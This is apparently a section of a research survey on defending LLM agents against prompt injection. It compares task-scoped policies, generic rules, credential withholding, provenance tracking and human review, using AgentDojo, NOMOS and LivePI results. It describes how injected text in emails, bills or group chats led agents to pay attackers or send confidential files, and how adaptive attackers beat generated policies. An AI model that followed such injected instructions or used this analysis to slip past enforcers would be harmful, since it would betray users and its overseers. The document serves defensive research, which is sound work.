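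The table gives attack success in AgentDojo's banking workplace for two agents, DiffusionGemma and the weaker LLaDA-2 Mini.

| Source of the policy | DiffusionGemma, fixed attacks | DiffusionGemma, adaptive | LLaDA-2 Mini, fixed attacks | LLaDA-2 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 7.5% | 77.8% | 9.3% | 19.4% |
| Reference | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.3% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 11.1% |
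| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.3% | 9.0% | 2.3% | 13.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.5% | 12.5% | 2.1% | 8.3% |

With DiffusionGemma, replacing the reference policy with a model's policy lowered security by 9 to 12.5 percentage points against the adaptive attacker, but by at most 1.5 points against the fixed attacks. The usual benchmark test, which uses fixed attacks, would therefore have made the model's policies look almost as good as the reference ones.

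Both tests used the same policies against the same goals, and no hostile text had reached the models that selected the policies, so the extra successes came from the agent. The search made the undefended agent carry out the attacker's goal about ten times as often, and attack success under the models' policies rose seven- to ninefold. This is roughly what the earlier formula for an isolated policy, P(A | δ) × P(B), predicts when the attacker improves the wording and the policy stays the same.

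The policies stopped a much smaller share of the successful attacks when the agent was LLaDA-2 Mini. The researchers tested it on a quarter of the pairs, where the adaptive attacker succeeded 7 times out of 36 without a policy and 3 to 5 times with a policy written by a model. A weak agent may carry out an attacker's goal mainly when that goal resembles the user's task, which is also when a policy has to be permissive. The request itself would then make the agent's failures and the policy's failures correlated, but the counts are too small to establish this.

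Part of the gap in banking reflects a different balance between security and usefulness. Under adaptive attack, the DiffusionGemma agent completed 44% of user tasks with the reference policies and 51–55% with the models' policies. CoDA's rule format may explain this difference. If a banking request doesn't contain a value that the code can check, such as an account number that appears only in a bill, the check on that argument does nothing. The policy must then either forbid payments or allow them to any recipient. The reference policies probably forbade them more often. In the travel and office workplaces, by contrast, the system withholds the action until an approved source supplies the missing value.

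Cardei and colleagues also used evaluation results to refine the reference policies, which they present as an upper limit on policy quality, not as a deployable method. The 0% therefore shows that good enough policies exist for these goals, though the agent completes fewer tasks under them, and people writing policies for new requests may not do as well.

With DiffusionGemma, no adaptive attack succeeded in the other three workplaces under any model's policy. With LLaDA-2 Mini, one attack succeeded on Slack under GPT-5.6 Sol's policies and one under Gemini's. The zero for DiffusionGemma on Slack appears to rest on a sample of only 27 pairs, because the published task completion rates fit that number but not the full 105. If the true attack success rate were 5%, 27 attempts would still produce no successes about one time in four.

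The study also included a guardrail that relies on a language model to recognise the injection. In banking, 6.3% of adaptive attacks got past it, fewer than got past any model's policy. On Slack, 4.8% got past the guardrail and none got past the models' policies. A longer search might find text that defeats the guardrail more often. Still, enforcing a loose policy deterministically can evidently be less secure, at least for a time, than relying on a model that reads the hostile text.

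In banking, policies written by models from three competing companies let through similar numbers of attacks (13, 17 and 18 out of 144). That could mean all three policies were too permissive for the same requests, as we would expect if the cause was missing details in the requests. The researchers don't report how much the successful attacks overlapped.

### Open-ended tasks and live systems

AgentDojo's tasks are also easier for these policies than many real ones. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026), the DRIFT group's benchmark, has 60 tasks that the agent can't fully plan in advance. They average 7.1 steps and give the agent about 33 tools, compared with 3.5 steps and 20 tools in AgentDojo. Every task also includes a useful instruction from a third party, such as a shop's request to log in before paying, so a defence can't succeed by ignoring all instructions in tool results.

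Progent's utility dropped sharply on these tasks, which Li and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of assigning accurate permissions over a larger set of tools. If the policy writer loosened its rules to regain that utility, attackers would have more permitted calls to exploit. The benchmark's 560 security tests use a fixed attack template by default, so they reveal overly strict policies better than they measure resistance to attackers who know about the protection.

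*AutoDojo* runs its adaptive attacks on tasks from both AgentDojo and AgentDyn, and it sorts user requests by how much they leave open. Some state the action and all its details, some state the action but leave details to a document, and some tell the agent to do whatever the document says. Across the defences, attacks succeeded much more often on requests that left the action open. These requests also give a policy writer the least information, but the overall success rates don't separate the agent's failures from the policy's.

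Simulated workplaces may also miss attack routes that exist in real ones. In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) attacked a working OpenClaw installation with live test accounts for email and chat and a small cryptocurrency wallet. Between 10.7% and 29.6% of the 169 attacks succeeded on each of five models, including GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6. Instructions that an unverified member posted in a group chat worked on every model. That route would be a serious problem for a generated policy, because software that treats such a message as the user's request would also pass it to the policy writer. The study doesn't test this. Its own defence, a text filter combined with tool-call checks that the researchers tailored to the benchmark, stopped every attack they tried with GPT-5.3-Codex.

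### An experiment to measure dependence

None of these tests reports how often the policy would have permitted the attacker's call in episodes where the agent ignored the injection. To measure dependence directly, researchers would have to record both events in every episode and change one possible cause at a time:

1. **The policy writer's input.** The same model writes each policy from the request and reviewed tool descriptions alone, then with trusted context added, then with updates from tool results. Where the added material contains planted text, a matching run uses the same material without it. Comparing the two separates the effect of hostile text from the effect of having more information.
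2. **The policy writer's model.** Several agents work with several policy writers, including each model paired with itself, while the writers' input stays isolated.
3. **The request.** Each task comes in a version with every detail, one with details missing and one that leaves the action to a document.
4. **The attacker.** One attacker uses a fixed list, another optimises text against the agent alone, and a third optimises it against the agent and the policy writer together. A fourth reads the policy and picks a harmful goal that it permits.

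The test software would save every version of the policy and every call the agent proposes, including blocked ones. It would also run the attacker's call through the enforcer in every episode. Refusal messages can change what an agent tries next, so in some runs the enforcer should record its decisions without acting on them. Those runs should take place in a simulation, where calls can't cause real harm.

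Aljumaily and colleagues used an automatic rule to decide whether the agent had proposed the attacker's call. They had two people label samples of 100 episodes by hand, and these labels agreed with the rule in 96–100% of cases. The few disagreements were mostly about paraphrased or malformed attempts. The researchers had already changed the rule after an earlier check, because it counted an agent as obeying when it read a secret file but didn't send it.

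To isolate the effect of sharing a model, let J(a, w) be the share of agent a's harmful proposals that policies from writer w permit. For models 1 and 2:

Shared-model effect = [J(1,1) − J(1,2)] − [J(2,1) − J(2,2)]

Suppose model 1's policies permit 10% of the harmful calls that agent 1 proposes, and model 2's policies permit 6% of them. For agent 2's harmful calls, both permit 8%. The effect is (10 − 6) − (8 − 8) = 4 percentage points. If one model's policies were looser by the same amount for both agents, both brackets would change equally and the effect would stay the same.

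Joint failures are rare, so such an experiment needs many episodes. In the earlier example, the agent issues the attacker's call in 40% of episodes and the policy permits it in 5%, so both would happen together in 2% of episodes if they were independent. If the true rate were 3%, researchers would need about 1,000 independent episodes to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. AgentDojo has nearly that many pairs, 949, but they share 97 user requests, and a fixed policy is the same for every attack on a request. The pairs therefore contain much less information than 949 separate cases. Each combination of agent and policy writer would also need its own set of episodes.

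Researchers could test the fourth attacker first and with little effort, because the test doesn't require an agent. They could take the policies that a model has written for those 97 requests and search each one for a harmful call that it permits. The share of policies that permit such a call would give P(B) for an attacker who is free to choose the goal.

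## Which designs reduce the dependence on the model that writes the policy?

Keeping tool results away from the policy writer addresses shared hostile text, which is only one of the three causes of joint failure. The agent and the writer may still be similar models or misread the same vague request. Other designs move decisions from the writer to a person, a fixed list, a checking program or a record of where data came from. They all still need somebody to supply a rule, a label or a judgement, and most make the agent fail at some legitimate tasks.

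### Rules the policy writer can't override

Progent lets people add generic policies, which hold for every task and stay fixed while the agent works. An organisation might use one for its data rules, a developer to restrict a sensitive tool, and a user to protect personal files. The enforcer handles each call as follows:

1. It checks the call against the generic policy.
2. If a generic rule forbids the call, the enforcer blocks it without consulting the task's policy.
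3. If a generic rule allows the call, the call runs, again without consulting the task's policy.
4. If no generic rule applies, the task's policy decides.

Suppose a company forbids email to outside addresses. Injected text might cause the policy writer to allow email to the attacker, and a careless user might approve the change. The enforcer would still block the email at step 2, before checking the new rule.

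Let G be the generic policy, P the task's policy, and F(G) the set of calls that G explicitly forbids. With A(P) as the set of calls that P allows, the procedure gives:

A(G, P) = A(G) ∪ (A(P) ∖ F(G))

The combined policy can't allow a call in F(G), whatever the model writes in P. Shi and colleagues state a stronger guarantee, A(G, P) ⊆ A(G), which doesn't follow from their procedure because P can allow a call that G doesn't mention. In their AgentDojo tests, the generic policy allowed only read-only tools, but the task policies could still allow payments.

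Step 3 also means that a human permission overrides a model's restriction. If an administrator allows all web requests, the policy writer can't limit them for a task that involves private data. Cedar, the policy language that Amazon Web Services (AWS) uses in its AgentCore product, avoids this problem. AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* explains that a call needs at least one rule that permits it, and that any rule that forbids it takes precedence.

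Generic rules have to suit every task, which makes them imprecise. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, measured this limitation using 600 invented tasks from a fictional company with six departments. Three rules banned risky combinations of permissions, such as reading a database and making web requests, with exceptions for departments whose work required both. Noyan applied the rules to each department's standing permissions and weighted every permission from 1 to 3 by risk. The rules removed 11.5–13.6% of the weighted total in three departments and nothing in the other three.

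They also blocked 57 legitimate tasks (6% of the tasks in engineering, 22% in security and 31% in data analysis). Of these, 56 didn't need both permissions in the banned combination. They failed because the department held both and the rule removed one. Noyan suggests blocking one permission only after an agent has used the other, which would avoid most of these failures, but didn't test this.

### Choosing from a fixed list

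A model that writes rules freely can produce any rule the format allows, so nobody can inspect all the possibilities beforehand. If the model instead has to choose from a list of policies that people have written, it can only permit calls that at least one of those policies allows. Developers can search each policy for harmful calls before deployment. Injected text could still make the model choose the most permissive policy on the list.

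A fixed list can't contain every recipient or amount that users will mention. CoDA therefore uses code to fill in the values for predefined checks, but this doesn't help when the request leaves the value out.

Noyan's system uses a list of fifteen permissions, such as reading a database or sending external email. Before the task starts, a classifier reads the task description and selects permissions. The agent receives the corresponding credentials only if its department is also entitled to them. The classifier is RoBERTa-large, a language model with 355 million parameters that Noyan trained on 500 of the tasks. On the other 100, it did about as well overall as Claude Haiku 4.5, which had six examples to learn from, but the two made different mistakes:

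| Result on 100 test tasks | RoBERTa-large | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that received an unnecessary permission | 23% | 42% |
| Tasks that lacked a necessary permission | 21% | 11% |
| Average risk weight of unnecessary permissions | 0.63 | 1.12 |

Before the experiments, Noyan set a standard for deployment that required a precision of at least 0.90 and fewer than 10% of tasks lacking a permission they needed. No setting of either model met both conditions. The study also reports that the classifier and department limits together removed 84.4% of the risk-weighted permissions, compared with giving every agent all fifteen. But the removed permissions include some that the tasks needed. The published averages imply that a perfect classifier would have removed at most about 86%, because most tasks need few permissions. The 84.4% therefore mainly shows that granting all fifteen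 is excessive.

Noyan simulated having ordinary code decide when to allow external email, using a fixed list of approved cases. Precision rose from 0.915 to 0.940, and the share of tasks that lacked a permission fell from 21% to 18%.

### Withholding credentials at the start

Noyan argues that an agent can't misuse a credential it never received, however it reasons. Unlike a check on tool calls, withholding credentials still works if the agent finds a route around the enforcer. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that such a route exists when Progent runs as a separate proxy, because the proxy can't control tools built into the agent.

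But the protection is independent only of the agent's reasoning. The classifier that decides which credentials to issue is still a language model, and it reads a task description that an attacker may be able to influence. Noyan concedes that the classifier "will faithfully over-grant on a poisoned description". If an employee types the task, the classifier is as well isolated as any policy writer that finishes before the agent starts. If another agent writes the description after reading a customer's email, hostile text can reach both the classifier and the agent. Noyan simulated failure by removing the classifier rather than attacking it, so the study doesn't show how easily injected text would mislead it.

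Credentials also tend to be broad. Permission to send external email covers every outside address, so withholding it protects tasks that don't need email, but a message can still be redirected in a task that does need it. In Noyan's results, unnecessary permission to read databases made up 34% of the remaining weighted risk. Noyan proposes splitting that permission according to how sensitive the data is.

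Parkinson and colleagues propose credentials that the agent can gain and lose during a task. The owner sets the most an agent may ever hold. The agent starts with little and spends a limited budget to borrow more, and the extra permissions expire. Borrowing costs more as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination, such as having read untrusted text, having read sensitive data and being able to send data out. If φ is the share of that combination the agent already has, the multiplier is:

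s = 1 ÷ (1 − φ)

The agent's cost is 1.5 times the normal amount with one of the three properties and three times with two. The software refuses any request that would give the agent all three, and no model can waive this limit. The software also counts earlier permissions after they expire, because the agent may remember what it read. Parkinson and colleagues present the idea as a research proposal and haven't tested it.

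### Checking rules before anyone relies on them

Many organisations already have written policies, such as a bank's rules on whom its assistant may pay. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) uses a language model to turn such a document into rules once, before any task begins, so the model never reads a user's request or a tool result while writing them. The model extracts candidate rules several times, and the system keeps those that win a majority vote. Ordinary code then checks each candidate against the tool definitions and repairs or rejects the faulty ones. The remaining rules govern every later task.

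The checks found that 37% of the candidate rules for airline customer service and 13% of those for retail could not work as written. One clause told the agent to authenticate the customer before doing anything else. The model's rule blocked every tool until authentication, including the two tools that perform it. Another rule required the customer's confirmation before the agent could look up a flight's status. Even with a more capable model, six of the 91 candidates referred to arguments that the tools don't have.

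Yu and colleagues also ran the finished rules over recordings of an unprotected agent. During development, this test exposed a rule that would have refused 95.9% of the relevant calls in successful runs. The test finds rules that are too strict, and running it on recorded attacks could reveal rules that are too loose, at least for those attacks.

Some of the checks directly affected security. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, 14.3% of attacks succeeded through a tool call when rules were compiled without one of the checks, and none did once it was added. But in the travel tasks, an attack still succeeded because a rule was weaker than the clause it came from. The checks compare a rule with the tools' definitions, which don't contain the organisation's intentions.

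AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes a more rigorous mathematical check. AWS's software turns Cedar rules into logical formulas and looks for rules that allow everything or can never apply, such as one that requires a customer to be in the gold and platinum tiers at once. This check would miss a refund limit of $5,000 if the administrator had meant $500.

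Yu and colleagues compared NOMOS with Progent on AgentDojo's banking tasks, using the open-weight model Gemma 4 26B as the agent and as Progent's policy writer:

| Defence | Attack success | Tasks solved under attack | Tasks solved without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 64.9% | 79.2% |
| Progent | 5.6% | 52.1% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS | 0.0% | 67.4% | 70.8% |

The 5.6% amounts to 16 successful attacks on Progent, all on four tasks in which the user hadn't given the recipient's account. Nine came from one request to pay a bill the same way as last month. This is the clearest measurement so far of a vague request making the agent and its policy fail together. But Progent could update its policies in this test, so injected text may also have contributed.

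NOMOS did better because its written policy permits payments only to accounts that the user has named or that appear in the transaction history. That rule applies however vaguely the user words the request. In the four tasks where Progent failed, the rule stopped 37 attempts to pay the attacker. It also blocked one of the legitimate payments, because the correct account appeared only in the bill. In 8 of the 288 attack runs, the agent paid the injected amount to someone already in the history, which the policy allows. The policy might also allow payments to an attacker who had once sent the user a small payment.

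The researchers tested their own system, and Progent didn't have the written policy that helped NOMOS. The test included only 16 user tasks, so the difference in how many the two systems solved without an attack could be due to chance. Still, the results suggest that a rule from outside the request can fill a gap that a better policy writer could not fill from the request alone.

A policy writer also depends on tool descriptions, which the tool's provider may have written to mislead. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) adds evidence from the tool's behaviour. Its system records what each tool does to the operating system and what happens in a trial run, and it can examine the source code. It then applies logical rules to decide whether to admit the tool, for instance rejecting one that can both run shell commands and use the network. Ravindran and Deochake tested eight ordinary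 tools and eight malicious versions with unchanged descriptions.

With descriptions, system records and trial runs, these rules judged 88% of the tools correctly. Source code revealed more hidden behaviour but led the rules to reject more harmless tools. ToolGuardian also checks individual calls during a task. In 20 test scenarios, the logical rules, a conventional scoring program and a language model all made every decision correctly, so the test was too easy to show whether logic decides better than a model. The logical rules do have the advantage of giving the same answer every time.

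### Tracking where an argument came from

When a request leaves out an account number, a rule can restrict where the number comes from, as ToolFence's rules do. It could accept a number from the company's supplier records and refuse one from an email, if the software can track the number from its source to the payment.

FORGE, which Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) present in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, records which events may have influenced each action. In their example, a user asks for a summary of a supplier's document, which contains a hidden instruction to send internal data to an outsider:

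1. The agent reads the document, which FORGE treats as untrusted input.
2. Following the hidden instruction, the agent reads a confidential file, which FORGE treats as sensitive.
3. The agent tries to email an outside address. It has already read both files, so FORGE records that the email may depend on both.
4. The policy forbids external messages that depend on untrusted input and sensitive data, so FORGE blocks the email.

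The researchers write this policy in Datalog, a logical language for databases. In ordinary notation, an action a is forbidden if:

ExternalSend(a) ∧ Tainted(a) ∧ HasSecret(a)

Both labels spread along the chain of events. If the agent summarises the untrusted document and uses the summary in an email, the email is tainted too. No model has to recognise the injection, and rewording the injection doesn't remove the label.

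Somebody still has to decide which sources are untrusted and which data is sensitive. Palumbo and colleagues assume that the policy correctly expresses the user's intentions, and they treat any harm it permits as out of scope. FORGE can also use a language model to translate a policy from English into Datalog. The policy then depends on a model again, though the model can finish translating before any task begins.

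Labels that spread this way can also stop useful work. If a customer asks by email for their account balance, the reply depends on untrusted text, contains private data and goes to an outside address. The rule above would block it, so the organisation would need to write an exception defining when a customer may receive their own data.

Other systems of this kind have similar drawbacks. CaMeL tracks which data may flow into each call. According to Yu and colleagues' summary of its results, it solved 3 to 32 percentage points fewer tasks than an undefended agent, depending on the model. FIDES labels data for confidentiality and trustworthiness and tracks those labels through the agent's work, but Shi and colleagues point out that developers must first label every data source.

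Before a tool call runs, PACE, from Li and colleagues, freezes the arguments and compares each one with values from earlier in the session to find its origin. It also checks the call's effects against an authorisation derived from the user's request. Text from the agent can't widen that authorisation. The deployer assigns the origin labels and describes what each tool can do. PACE recognises a secret in several standard encodings, but it can miss one that has been paraphrased, translated or split into fragments.

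In a search adapted to PACE, none of 30 attempts caused an effect the user hadn't authorised. However, the researchers' formal guarantee doesn't cover the version they tested, which can restore a call that the origin check has blocked or alter a call without checking it again. When the researchers removed parts of the system in turn, they found that most of the security gain came from checking effects against the request, while tracking origins apparently contributed less. The effect check still depends on how well the request states what the user wants.

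### Who reviews the rules, and how often

Human review could address all three causes of joint failure, because a person may know who the accountant is or which supplier changed banks. In Progent's tests, no attacks succeeded when a person had to approve every expansion, but the researchers assumed that the person would catch every malicious one. In Anthropic's test of its coding agent, only 13.6% of testers refused a plainly dangerous command. If reviewers of tool calls did the same, they would approve about 86% of the attacker's calls.

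Parkinson and colleagues expect users to approve broad permissions so that they can get on with their work, and AWS also warns of approval fatigue. Human review therefore seems more useful for rules that last. An administrator can review a generic policy once to protect every later task, while a user has to review a new task policy for each request. But the administrator can't know what a particular request will need.

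Software can make the review easier by showing what a change does. AWS gives the example of a rule that allows bulk discounts on orders of at least 50 items, except for limited-edition products. Someone then limits the exception to limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. The new rule allows a discount on an order of 73 limited-edition items, which the old one didn't, even though the added condition makes it look stricter. The analysis shows that the new policy is more permissive, much as Progent's solver identifies an expansion. The reviewer still has to decide whether the company wants to give that discount.

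### Using a different model

Using another company's model to write the policy is easy to try, but it addresses only the failures that occur because the agent and the policy writer share a model. Even for those failures the benefit is uncertain, because models from different companies share many errors and Progent's results showed no clear gain from separating the two roles.

The text a model reads when it writes the policy may matter more than which model it is. Yu and colleagues used Gemma 4 26B both to compile the rules and to run the agent, yet no attack succeeded in the banking tests. The rules it compiled for airline and retail service did about as well as those from a frontier model or a person, within the precision of the tests. The model read only the organisation's document when it wrote the rules, so an attack on the agent couldn't affect them.

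The table compares how the designs affect each cause of joint failure.

| Design | Shared hostile text | Shared model | Vague request | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic prohibitions | Removes it for the calls they forbid | Removes it for the same calls | Removes it for the same calls | Blocked 6–31% of tasks in three of Noyan's departments |
| Choice from a fixed list | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Little effect | 21% of tasks lacked a permission with RoBERTa-large |
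| Rules compiled from a written policy | Removes it if outsiders can't edit the policy | Errors remain, but people can check them once | The request can't loosen the rules | 8 points fewer banking tasks solved with NOMOS |
| Credentials withheld at the start | Removes it if the task description is clean | Little effect | Little effect within a broad permission | Tasks fail when the agent lacks a credential |
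| Tracking of origins | Removes it for labelled flows | Depends on who writes the rules | Helps when the right source is known | Labels, exceptions and 3–32 points fewer tasks with CaMeL |
| Human review | Depends on the reviewer | Depends on the reviewer | Helps if the reviewer knows the missing detail | Time and approval fatigue |
| A different model | No effect | May reduce it | No effect | A second model to run |

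A deployer could combine several of these designs. A sensible combination for payments would forbid unknown recipients in every task, take account numbers only from supplier records, and ask a person about the rest. The policy writer would then choose the tools for each task, where its mistakes would do less harm.

### What current products do

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy lets a language model draft permissions for a whole deployment rather than for each user request. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced its general release on 3 March. An administrator describes in English which tools an agent may call and under what conditions, and a model translates the description into rules in the Cedar policy language. Software then checks the rules against a schema built from the tool descriptions and looks for logical errors, and any errors it finds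 guide corrections to the rules.

The model therefore works from the administrator's text and the schema of the gateway that connects the agent to its tools. AWS doesn't say whether the model also reads the free text in a tool provider's description. It tells policy authors to check that the generated rules match their requirements and to avoid vague conditions such as a "reasonable" amount. The documentation doesn't describe any step where the agent's end user approves the rules. Once the rules are in force, the gateway blocks everything they don't permit and hides from the agent any tool they would always deny.

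AWS has since extended the drafting to another policy language. *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes importing whole policy documents written in prose, which resembles the approach in NOMOS.

In Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, people set the permissions. Its *Policy engine* explains that users and administrators define rules that allow a tool call, deny it or require the user's confirmation, and store them in files that the program loads.

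Google's browser agent comes closer to a task-scoped policy. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a design that limits each task to relevant websites. The agent's planning model proposes sites, and a separate gating function determines which ones the agent may read and which it may also click and type on. When the agent tries to visit a new site, a variant of a model called the User Alignment Critic checks whether the site is relevant. At launch, Chrome used a simpler version that tracked only the sites where the agent could act.

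The critic also checks each action the agent proposes. Google built it with Gemini, the same model family as the planner, and designed it to receive only metadata about the action, not unfiltered web content. The gating functions don't receive untrusted web content either. Hostile text therefore can't reach the critic or the gating functions directly, but it can influence what the planner proposes, as happened with ToolFence's judge on long attacks. Parker gives no attack success rates.

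Chrome asks the user to confirm certain actions rather than approve the list of sites as a whole. It asks before the agent opens certain sensitive sites, such as banks, which Chrome identifies from a fixed list, and before the agent signs in with a saved password. For purchases, payments and messages, Parker says only that the agent "will try to pause" and ask the user to give permission or complete the step.
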